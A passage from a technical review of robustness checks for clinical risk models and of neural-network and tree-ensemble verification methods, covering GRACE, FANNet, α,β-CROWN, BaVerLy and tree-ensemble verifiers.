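The idea that errors are more likely near the threshold comes from problems where the threshold marks even odds. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate, so that 9% of patients given a risk of 9% have an event. If the threshold for "high" risk is 50%, a patient at 49% or 51% has about a 50% chance of being misclassified, and that chance falls as a patient's risk gets further from the threshold in either direction.

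Medical thresholds are usually much lower because missing a heart attack is worse than raising a false alarm. With a threshold of 10%, the same accurate model behaves as follows.

| Predicted risk | Category | Chance that the outcome contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | low | 1% |
| 9% | low | 9% |
| 11% | high | 89% |
| 30% | high | 70% |

Errors still become more common towards the boundary on each side. But the patient at 30%, whose category is secure, is far more likely to be "misclassified" than the patient at 9%, whose category could change with one more reading. The model has made no mistake in either case. A high-risk rating is a sensible warning for someone with a 30% risk, even though seven in ten such patients will not have the predicted event.

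A patient's distance from the boundary also doesn't reflect factors the model leaves out. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, point out that two cases with identical features can belong to different classes, so even an ideal classifier makes errors. Two men with the same eight GRACE values are at the same point in risk-factor space, and so at the same distance from the boundary. If one dies and the other recovers, no check of the neighbourhood around that point could have predicted the difference.

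### Passing flagged patients to a second model

Martins then tested a practical use for the flag. The test used GRACE's classification when the tool found a patient's category secure, and a second model's classification otherwise. The candidates for the second model were the older risk scores PURSUIT and TIMI and five models trained on the Santa Cruz data, including a decision tree, which classifies patients through a series of yes-or-no questions.

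In each of 50 runs, Martins split the patients at random, using 67% for training and the rest for testing. Because events were rare, Martins added artificial event patients to the training data, made by blending the records of real ones. Martins also tried two box sizes, the original narrow one and a wide one that allows ±6 years, ±8 beats per minute, ±9 mmHg and ±0.3 mg/dL. About a quarter of patients go to the second model with the wide box, compared with a sixth with the narrow one.

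| Who decides | Share decided by GRACE | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE alone | 100% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| PURSUIT alone | 0% | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree alone | 0% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| GRACE, then PURSUIT, narrow | 83.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| GRACE, then PURSUIT, wide | 74.3% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| GRACE, then decision tree, narrow | 83.7% | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
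| GRACE, then decision tree, wide | 74.3% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

PURSUIT added two or three points of specificity with no visible increase in missed events. Over all 460 patients, that would mean roughly 9 to 13 fewer false alarms. The decision tree removed more false alarms, about 26 in the narrow setting, but it also missed about one more event there and about four more in the wide setting. The other second models mostly did worse, and TIMI lowered specificity to 0.51 in both settings.

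None of the combinations raised sensitivity, and in the narrow setting an increase was almost impossible. The six missed events were all in the "confident" group, so those patients never reached the second model. The only possible exception is the patient whom only one of the two analyses counts as an event.

On its own, the decision tree rated most patients low-risk, and Martins suggests that it improved the results because this bias offset GRACE's tendency to rate patients near the boundary as high-risk. If so, the tree may be unnecessary. Rating every flagged patient low-risk, without a second model, would give a specificity of 269/427 = 0.63, a sensitivity of 25/33 = 0.76 and an F1 of 0.23. That is about as good as the tree in the narrow setting, although the comparison is rough because the tree's figures are averages over random test groups. The rule would change the category of only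 the 43 patients just above the threshold, so it amounts to raising the threshold slightly, which a hospital could do without a model checker.

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. Each test group had about 152 patients and 11 events, so detecting or missing one event changed sensitivity by about 9 percentage points. The 50 runs reused the same 460 people, and Martins reports the averages without their spread.

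Martins acknowledges that the work covered one medical use and one kind of model, that no doctors gave feedback, and that the data set was arguably too small to train the second models, even with the artificial patients. Martins considers the data set large enough to evaluate the check itself, since GRACE needed no training. It is large enough to measure running times, but two events in the flagged group are too few to determine whether flagged patients have worse predictions. At the same rate, a study would need about 11,500 patients to observe 50 events in that group.

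### A reliability score for 418 heart patients

A later Coimbra project, Sousa's *Reliability of machine learning models based on data density principles* (2025), studied the question with more patients and a different definition of closeness. It used records of patients admitted to Coimbra's university hospital with a heart attack between 2009 and 2016. Of these 1,544 patients, 1,391 had usable data. Sousa trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to predict death within six months from the eight GRACE risk factors. Sousa then tested it on 418 patients, of whom 46 had died.

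Sousa then gave each prediction a reliability between 0 and 1 in three ways. The first compares the patient with the training patients, giving the nearest ones the most weight:

reliability = (total weight of training patients whose outcome matches the prediction) / (total weight of all training patients).

The first method gives a patient at distance d the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The second sorts the training patients into two clusters and measures how strongly the new patient belongs to the cluster that matches the prediction. The third draws the smallest convex shape around the training patients who died and measures how far inside or outside it the new patient lies.

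The correlation between reliability and correctness was 0.66 for the first method, 0.13 for the second and 0.57 for the third. The third rose to 0.67 after Sousa tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest correlation. None of these methods measures distance to the decision boundary, so they don't directly test the idea behind the GRACE tool. The results do suggest that the outcomes of similar past patients can help predict whether a prediction will be right.

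The predicted category alone, however, gives at least as much information about whether a prediction is correct. The published accuracy and specificity correspond to correct predictions for 287 of the 372 survivors and 38 of the 46 patients who died. A prediction of survival was therefore right 287 times out of 295, and a prediction of death 38 times out of 123. A "reliability score" of 1 for every predicted survival and 0 for every predicted death would correlate with correctness at 0.73, higher than any of the three methods. There is a hint of this problem in Sousa's own analysis, where about 75% of the correct predictions with a reliability below 0.2 were for patients who died. A doctor who dismissed low-reliability predictions would have dismissed many correct predictions of death. A fairer test would compare reliability with correctness separately among predicted deaths and predicted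 survivals.

### Distance to the boundary in image classifiers

The most direct evidence on distance comes from photographs. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated how far each image was from the decision boundary, defining this distance as the half-width of the smallest box centered on the image that contains a counterexample. They searched for counterexamples with a quick attack instead of a verifier, so the true distance may be smaller than they estimated.

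In one network, the median distance from the boundary was 8.91 (in units of 0.0001) for correctly classified images and 1.67 for misclassified ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction was further from the boundary than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time, so errors in this network do gather near it. One likely reason is that a photograph usually contains enough information to determine what it shows, whereas eight measurements on admission leave much of what happens to a patient in the next month uncertain.

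Even for images, the same distance can mean different things for different networks. Yan and Weng retrained the network on deliberately altered images, a standard way to make classifiers more robust. The medians rose to 33.38 for correct predictions and 4.91 for wrong ones, while the 83% figure fell only to 82%. A check with a half-width of 2 in the same units would flag more than half of the original network's errors but fewer than half of the retrained network's, because retraining had made the wrong predictions more robust along with the right ones. For a second, larger network, the same kind of training improved error detection from 93% to 95%, so the effect varies with the model.

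The network's own confidence is an alternative to distance that takes much less computation. With networks that Yan and Weng trained by their own method, distance separated right from wrong predictions better than confidence did on a set of small images (96% against 94%), but worse on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection (85% against 87%).

### Changing the model instead of the patient

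Detavernier and De Bock's 2025 study keeps the patient's values fixed and varies the model. Their classifiers work from a table of probabilities for every combination of features and class. They replace a share ε of that table with the least favourable alternative and find the smallest ε that changes the prediction. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the patient's features together with the most likely and second most likely class, the answer is

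ε = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂).

A second version changes each of the model's component probabilities separately. In tests on artificial data, both versions still separated reliable from unreliable predictions when the training set was small or came from a different population, while common measures of uncertainty got worse at this.

In the follow-up, *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) used 14 public data sets. They ranked the test predictions by each measure, rejected them one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. The component-wise robustness measure came first on 6 of the 14 data sets with naive Bayes, a simple classifier, and on 7 with a type of forest model. When they trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and corrupted a fifth of the feature values, the measure came first on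 9.

The two heart data sets were less favourable to the robustness measure. With naive Bayes and full training data, it scored 0.856 on Heart Disease, against 0.871 for the best uncertainty measure, and 0.892 against 0.951 on SPECT Heart. It also scored lower on both with the forest model. With little and corrupted training data, it scored slightly higher on Heart Disease (0.769 against 0.767) but still lower on SPECT Heart. The study also removed all continuous features, so it can't show how predictions respond to a small change in blood pressure.

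*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) removes that restriction with a measure that accepts any type of feature and works for any classifier that estimates class probabilities directly. The paper uses this measure to choose which of several classifiers should decide each case. Martins's experiment had a similar aim, but it always applied GRACE first and did not consider the second model's own robustness.

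Another study varies both the patient and the model. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, trained 25 decision trees on resampled versions of the same data and gave each tree 100 points made up of the patient and 99 blends of that patient with similar ones. They then measured how much the trees agreed with one another and how consistently each tree put the 100 points in one category. Each tree can be stable while the trees disagree about the category, and a local check of a single tree would miss that disagreement.

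In Singh and colleagues' heart-failure data, every ambiguous patient had the opposite pattern, in which the trees broadly agreed on where the boundary was and the patient lay on it. They interpret these patients as probable borderline cases and recommend review by a clinician rather than retraining, since the models already agree. Across their data sets, withholding the most ambiguous predictions improved accuracy about as much as existing methods of deciding when a model should abstain.

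## Neural networks for leukaemia and heart disease

A doctor could check the GRACE score without a model checker by finding the worst value of each risk factor separately and adding up the points. This short calculation doesn't work for a neural network, because the network combines the risk factors before it produces a score.

Each neuron in the networks described here multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one alone:

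ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The results pass to the next layer of neurons, and the last layer produces one score for each category. The network assigns the patient to the category with the highest score.

For example, a single neuron might compute ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are rescaled risk factors that are both 0 for the patient. Raising either factor alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both to 1 gives an output of 1. Adding the two separate effects would therefore wrongly predict no change.

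Checking only the ends of each range can fail too. The sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals 1 at x = −1 and x = 1 but drops to 0 at x = 0. Checking the two ends of the age range was enough for GRACE because its points never fall as age rises. There is no such guarantee for any input of a trained network.

### Turning a network into states

In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by searching the combinations, much as the Coimbra group did with Spin. Their network classifies acute leukaemia as lymphoblastic (ALL) or myeloid (AML). The data came from 72 patients, with 7,129 gene measurements each. The researchers kept the five most informative genes, trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons on 38 patients, and tested it on the other 34, of whom it classified 32 correctly.

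They then wrote the network's weights and layers in the language of nuXmv, another model checker, and compared its output for the unaltered test samples with the known diagnoses. The check itself goes as follows:

1. Choose a large range of noise, such as ±40%.
2. Let nuXmv change each gene reading by any whole-number percentage of itself within that range.
3. If some combination of changes leads to the wrong diagnosis, shrink the range and try again.
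4. Stop when no counterexample remains.

The last range is the patient's noise tolerance. At ±11%, each gene has 23 possible values, so five genes give about 6.4 million combinations, compared with 2,079 in the GRACE box.

The 2019 version listed these combinations one by one. With n combinations and C categories, its model had 1 + nC states, or nearly 13 million for the leukaemia network at ±11%. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) describes its successor, FANNet+, which represents the noise as a symbol instead of a set of numbers. This shrinks the model to 1 + C states, or three for a network with two categories. The limits on the noise move into the property that nuXmv has to prove, which is that either the diagnosis is always correct or the noise at some point exceeds its limits. That property is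 harder to check than the old one, but the saving in states far outweighs the extra work. FANNet+ ran up to 8,000 times faster, and some checks that had taken hours finished in seconds.

Naseer and colleagues also compared the original FANNet with simply testing every noise combination on the leukaemia network. Testing was faster in their experiment, as it probably would have been for GRACE, but its time and memory use grew more steeply as the noise range widened. Part of the memory growth came from storing all the combinations in a table before the test started, which a program that generated them one at a time would not need to do.

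### Which patients changed category

For the second network, Naseer and colleagues used a public set of heart-disease records with 13 risk factors per patient. The network has three hidden layers and 622 adjustable parameters, and predicts whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. It was right for 36 of the 42 test patients (86%). The researchers added noise only to the four continuous risk factors, because they reasoned that real-world noise is much more likely to affect a continuous measurement than a discrete one.

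They tested every correctly classified patient at four noise levels. Counting up their results gives the following.

| Network | Noise | Patients with a counterexample | Patients with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | ±11% | 0 | 32 |
| Leukaemia | ±20% | 3 | 29 |
| Leukaemia | ±30% | 5 | 27 |
| Leukaemia | ±40% | 8 | 24 |
| Heart disease | ±2% | 5 | 31 |
| Heart disease | ±5% | 8 | 28 |
| Heart disease | ±8% | 10 | 26 |
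| Heart disease | ±10% | 13 | 23 |

The counts can only rise with the noise, because each wider box contains the narrower ones.

A 2% change in a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg is 2.6 mmHg, which is less than the ordinary variation between two readings in the same visit. If blood pressure was one of the four factors, a realistic error in it, together with equally small errors in the other three, could have changed the prediction for five of the 36 patients. The two sets of percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that the leukaemia network is more stable, even though it looks far more so. Whether 11% is a wide margin depends on how closely a laboratory can reproduce a gene reading, and neither FANNet study measured that.

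FANNet compares the network's output with the true diagnosis, so it can check only patients whom the network classifies correctly. This excluded two leukaemia patients and six heart patients. Comparing the output with the network's original classification, as in the definition of local robustness given earlier, would have allowed checks on all 42 heart patients.

### The weakest patient sets the network's tolerance

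Naseer and colleagues report a single noise tolerance of ±11% for the leukaemia network. In the 2023 study, the heart network's tolerance is below 1%. Each tolerance is the largest noise at which no test patient has a counterexample.

The minimum tolerance across patients is a reasonable way to describe a network to somebody deciding whether to buy it, but it can be badly misleading for an individual patient. The heart network's tolerance is below 1% because of the patient closest to the decision boundary, yet 23 of the 36 patients keep their category at ±10%. A doctor who heard only the network's figure would distrust all of those predictions. In the leukaemia group, three patients have a personal tolerance between 11% and 20%, and 24 have one of at least 40%. In the 2019 study, some patients' diagnoses held even at 50%.

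The minimum also depends on how many patients the researchers tested, because adding a patient can lower it but never raise it. With enough patients, it would approach zero for almost any useful network, since some patients will lie very near the boundary. The ±11% therefore describes only these 32 patients, and the next patient could have a tolerance of 3%.

Noise tolerance also differs between the two diagnoses. In both studies, noise changed AML results to ALL much more readily than the reverse. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the leukaemia training data, about 70% of which were ALL samples. If they are right, ALL results are stable partly because the network is biased towards ALL. This is a milder form of the problem with a model that is perfectly robust because it classifies every patient as low-risk.

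The researchers' second kind of conclusion from their counterexamples held up less well. None of the counterexamples collected in 2019 involved an increase in the fifth gene, so the network seemed insensitive to increases there. FANNet+ was fast enough to collect many more, and a few of them did include such increases. Even a large set of counterexamples is only a sample, so the absence of increases in one gene doesn't prove that they are harmless. To prove that, the model checker would have to search a range that contains only increases in that gene and find no counterexamples.

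### Readings between the percentages, and readings of zero

The 11% figure is based on noise in whole percentages. For a gene reading of 1,000, the check covers 1,000 and 1,010 but nothing in between.

Often this doesn't matter. If the decision boundary is flat where it crosses the box, the worst point is a corner, and the whole-number grid includes every corner. But networks can bend, and it takes only three neurons to hide a counterexample between two grid points:

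b(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 1).

Here x is the noise in per cent. The function b is zero at every whole number but reaches 0.5 at x = 0.5. If the diagnosis changes whenever b exceeds 0.4, a search of whole percentages finds no counterexample at any noise level, although one lies half a per cent from the patient. Training is unlikely to produce such a spike, but with several inputs and many neurons, checking the grid alone cannot rule out something similar.

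A finer grid helps only to a limited extent. At ±11%, steps of 0.1% would give each gene 221 values, or about 527 billion combinations in all, and would still leave gaps.

The other limit is that FANNet makes noise proportional to the reading. If a patient's value is x and the noise level is N%, it allows a change of up to x × N/100 in either direction, so a value of zero cannot change at all. ST depression, the amount by which part of the electrocardiogram trace drops, is zero in many patients. For them, a check at ±10%, or even ±50%, would keep it at exactly 0 mm. The certificate would therefore not cover any change in ST depression, although a second recording might well show 0.5 mm.

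The size of a percentage range also depends on where the scale's zero is. With 2% noise, a body temperature of 37 °C can move by 0.74 °C. The same temperature in Fahrenheit is 98.6 °F, which can move by almost 2 °F, or 1.1 °C. The second box is about 50% wider, even though the patient and the thermometer are the same. Fixed ranges in the units of each measurement, like the ±3 mmHg in the GRACE check, avoid both problems.

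### Proving a whole box at once

Most verifiers cover the values between grid points by calculating limits on what the network can output anywhere in the box, rather than trying individual points.

The margin m is the network's score for the patient's current category minus its score for the other one. If m is positive everywhere in the box, the patient is locally robust. The verifier can prove this by finding a lower bound on m in the box that is above zero.

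Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to bound the network's output. The verifier starts with the range of each risk factor and works through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it uses the ends of the input ranges that give the smallest total, then those that give the largest. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

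Suppose one rescaled risk factor x can vary from −1 to 1, and the margin is

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is inconclusive. m would equal −0.5 only if both neurons output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

One remedy is to split the range at x = 0 and repeat the calculation on each half.

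| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In each half, one neuron is off. The margin is at least 0.5 in both halves, so it is positive over the whole range, including the values between grid points.

Linear relaxation reaches the same bound without a split. Instead of a fixed range for each neuron, it uses straight lines above and below the ReLU, and those lines still contain x. If a neuron's total z can run from l (negative) to u (positive), then

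αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the total is 1, so m ≥ 0.5.

The lines don't always fit so well. Consider

m = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5),

again for x from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 0.1, so the category is safe. But the upper line for the second neuron is 0.75x + 0.75, and even with the best choice of α, which is 0.75, the method can prove only that m ≥ −0.15. Splitting at zero settles it. Where x is positive, both neurons are on and m is exactly 0.1. Where x is negative, the first neuron is off and the second outputs at most 0.5, so m is at least 0.1 again.

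### Branch and bound

Repeated splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole box. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem in two, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest. It stops when nothing is left or when it finds a real counterexample. De Palma and Urban note that complete neural-network verifiers in general can be understood as branch and bound, even when their designers describe them differently.

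The verifier can split the range of a risk factor, as in the example, which works well when there are few factors. For the heart network's four continuous factors, halving each range once gives 16 smaller boxes. For an image with thousands of pixels, this would give far too many boxes to check, so the verifier instead splits a neuron into two cases, one where it is on and one where it is off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula and an exact answer is easy to get.

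A neuron is stable, and does not need to be split, if its total is positive throughout the box or negative throughout. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so 20 unstable neurons could produce about a million. A wider neighbourhood usually takes longer to check because more neurons can switch on or off within it.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, is named after refinements of these two ideas. The α is the slope of the lower line, which the program tunes separately for each neuron to get the best bound. The β part includes the on-or-off decisions from the splitting in the calculation of the lines.

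The competition also shows how much splitting adds. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples, tries tuned linear bounds and then stops. Ladner and colleagues report that on a set of small networks with 30 inputs, it proved 161 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which splits, proved 418. Each program found 662 counterexamples. An attack was enough to find the unstable cases, but more than half of the stable ones needed splitting to prove.

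### Handing the problem to a solver

Another group of verifiers comes from automated logic. They translate the network into a list of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any input satisfies all of them. Martins suggested this approach, called SMT, for larger risk models.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, 2026) used Marabou, a verifier of this kind, in a case study on dosing the antibiotic vancomycin. For a local check, the constraints would require each risk factor to lie within its interval, each layer's output to be correct for its input, and the other category's score to be at least as high as the current one. Any values that satisfy all these constraints are a counterexample.

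Weighted sums are easy for such a solver because they are linear equations. Each ReLU adds two possible cases. Either the total is negative and the output is zero, or the total is positive and the output equals it. The solver has to choose one case for each unstable neuron and backtrack when the choices contradict one another. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main ranking, also records combinations it has found to be impossible, such as two particular neurons both being on, and never tries them again.

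According to Sirman, current tools can only check properties that are linear statements about the inputs and outputs. A box and a comparison between two scores are both linear, but some medically sensible neighbourhoods aren't. If a model takes weight, height and body mass index (BMI) as separate inputs, a box lets them vary independently and includes impossible patients whose BMI doesn't match their weight and height. Excluding those patients requires the equation BMI = weight/height², which isn't linear. However, the competition's new specification format allows non-linear statements, and α,β-CROWN settled all 50 properties in a non-linear set about cruise control for cars.

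Verifiers can also disagree. While testing FANNet+ on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, Naseer and colleagues found a counterexample to a property that both Marabou and its predecessor, Reluplex, had reported as proved. They ran the counterexample through Marabou's own software and confirmed it was genuine. Either both proofs were wrong, or the programs had received slightly different versions of the property.

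### Why no verifier is always fast

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that both FANNet studies cite. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, since it only takes running the network once. But no known method quickly decides, for every network, whether a counterexample exists. A method that did would also quickly solve many other problems that seem equally hard, including timetabling and logic puzzles.

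For one of the competition's test sets, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic puzzles. The task in each is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to up to 100 variables satisfies a list of conditions. He then turned each puzzle into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Any verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also solve all puzzles of this type quickly.

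Yet four of the competing programs solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and gives little indication of how long a particular patient's check will take. The number of unstable neurons in her box is a better guide. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the computation required grows exponentially with that number, which can be small even in a large network.

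### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Results on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks show how much neural network verification has improved. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. In the 2023 study, FANNet+ ran out of time after two hours on the first safety property for all 45 networks. That property covers a wide region of flight conditions, which is much harder for a model checker than a box around one input. In 2026, three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property.

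The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the competition's test sets, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers with 30 inputs | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
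| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The classifiers in the first row are closest to a medical risk model because they are small and their properties are defined over boxes. One of the two networks has a medical purpose, which is to recognise queries for which a chatbot's advice could be harmful. FANNet's heart network is smaller still, with 13 inputs and 622 parameters. For a network of that size, a current verifier should be able to decide in seconds whether a property holds throughout a continuous box around each of the 36 patients, so there is no need to use a whole-number grid, which leaves the values between its points unchecked.

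Further down the table, size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of its properties. Some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both the transformer set and the set with 100 kinds of object, and left out properties that a simpler method could already prove. A random selection would therefore have produced better figures.

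Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. This result would be striking if correct, but it deserves some suspicion because the set contains almost no properties with known counterexamples. A program that wrongly answered "proved" every time would face little or no penalty. On other sets, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample.

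Even the best verification tools can fail to reach an answer on networks trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, with rates ranging from about 1% for two of the networks to 14% for another. If a check on a patient's scan ran out of time in the same way, the hospital would wait about 17 minutes and get only the answer "unknown".

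Writing a verifier has become easier as well. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the second-place program, Vibecheck, in two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck settled 3,108 properties on the main set of problems with no incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

Formal checks now also cover more types of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works out the set of outputs a network can produce from a whole set of inputs. It represents each set as a centre point plus a weighted mixture of directions, with linear limits on the weights. By changing what the directions stand for, the researchers extended the tool from ordinary measurements and pictures to videos, three-dimensional medical scans and networks that work on graphs, such as models of a power grid.

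For networks too large for this calculation, the tool samples points from the neighbourhood and uses statistics to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, rather than a certificate. Tumlin and colleagues use this mode for large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays.

### Checking many patients together

A hospital that wants to audit a model would run the check on hundreds of past patients. Most verifiers start from scratch for each patient, even when the network does almost the same calculation for many of them.

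Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a verifier, BaVerLy, that uses this overlap. It runs every input through the network, records which neurons are on, and groups inputs with similar patterns into small batches, usually of no more than eight. BaVerLy passes each input's box through the early layers separately, then merges the boxes at a middle layer and tries to verify the whole batch at once. It waits until a middle layer because two images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels, while the network's internal values for them grow more alike from layer to layer.

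If the joint proof succeeds, every input in the batch is locally robust. If it fails, BaVerLy identifies the input most likely to be responsible, removes it for a separate check and continues with the rest. The method remains sound and complete, so batching changes only how long verification takes.

The researchers tested BaVerLy on networks with 500 to 7,144 ReLU neurons, using sets of 100 images from the same class. On average, it was 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one. In the best case, a set of handwritten 1s on the 500-neuron network, the total time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75, or from about 14 minutes per image to three and a half. The comparison is with MIPVerify, the older verifier BaVerLy is built on, so it doesn't show whether batching would beat α,β-CROWN.

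These tests used no patient data, and the speed-up in a hospital would depend on how similar its patients are. When the researchers used the first 100 test images regardless of class, there were fewer similar images to group, and the speed-up ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 times. The inputs that BaVerLy had to remove from their batches tended to have a small gap between the network's two highest scores, and at least half of them had a counterexample.

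## Forests of decision trees and the question of the next patient

Many practitioners prefer ensembles of decision trees for tables of measurements, while neural networks are the usual choice for images. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which tree ensembles outperformed neural networks on such tables, and notes that data about individuals usually come in this form. A patient's admission record is a typical example.

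A decision tree compares one risk factor at a time with a threshold and branches on the result, until it reaches a leaf that holds a category or a number of points. An ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the forest averages the results or takes a majority vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their points. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, point out that a verifier can treat both kinds as a sum over trees followed by a simple final step.

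The tests on the path to a leaf define a box in risk-factor space, such as "systolic pressure of 140 or more, age 70 or more". The tree gives every patient in that box the same points. If two patients share a box in every tree, the whole ensemble gives them the same output. The trees therefore divide the space into a finite number of regions with constant output, and a verifier that checks every region also covers the values that fall between the points of a test grid.

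### Three trees and one patient

Consider an invented ensemble that adds up the points from three trees and calls a patient high-risk from a total of 7.

- Tree 1 gives 1 point for a systolic pressure below 140 mmHg. From 140 upwards it gives 3 points to patients under 70 and 5 points to older ones.
- Tree 2 gives 1 point under the age of 60 and 3 points from 60.
- Tree 3, a correction to the other two, gives 2 points for a pressure below 135 and none from 135.

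A 62-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 138 mmHg gets 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 points and is low-risk. The box around her extends 4 years and 5 mmHg in either direction, so it covers ages 58 to 66 and pressures from 133 to 143 mmHg.

The trees have 3, 2 and 2 leaves, which makes 12 combinations. Nobody in the box is 70, so one leaf of Tree 1 drops out and 8 combinations remain. Two of those are impossible because they require a pressure both below 135 and at least 140, which leaves six possible combinations.

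| Systolic pressure | Age | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 to below 135 | 58 to below 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 133 to below 135 | 60 to 66 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 135 to below 140 | 58 to below 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 135 to below 140 | 60 to 66 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 140 to 143 | 58 to below 60 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 140 to 143 | 60 to 66 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The total lies between 2 and 6, so the model is locally robust around this woman. Adding up each tree's highest reachable leaf would have given 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which would not have proved robustness, because two of those leaves can't be reached together. As with a neural network, checking only the corners of the box is not enough. The corners give totals of 4 or 6, but the lowest total, 2, occurs only in the middle range of pressures.

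### Why one tree is easy and a forest is hard

With a single tree, the verifier starts at the top and follows both branches whenever the patient's box includes values on both sides of a threshold. If all the leaves it reaches have the same category, the patient is locally robust. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives a version whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

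Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) calculate in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that an ensemble of ten trees with 64 leaves each has 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of leaves. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the general problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. But the problem is easy if every tree makes only one comparison, because the ensemble is then a sum of separate contributions from each risk factor, and the shortcut that works for GRACE gives the exact range over a box.

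Verifiers avoid building most combinations of paths through the trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's program, VoTE, first computes quick outer limits on the output. If those are too wide, it goes through the trees one by one, considering only combinations of paths that a single patient could follow. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found this practical for data with few inputs and forests of up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20.

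Devos and colleagues prune the trees and pass the remainder to an SMT solver. If the solver runs out of time, their program splits the region at the threshold that removes the most leaves and starts again on each half. A doctor who stops it early still learns which parts of the region are settled. The user can also add background knowledge as a formula, which could exclude impossible patients, such as those whose diastolic pressure is above their systolic.

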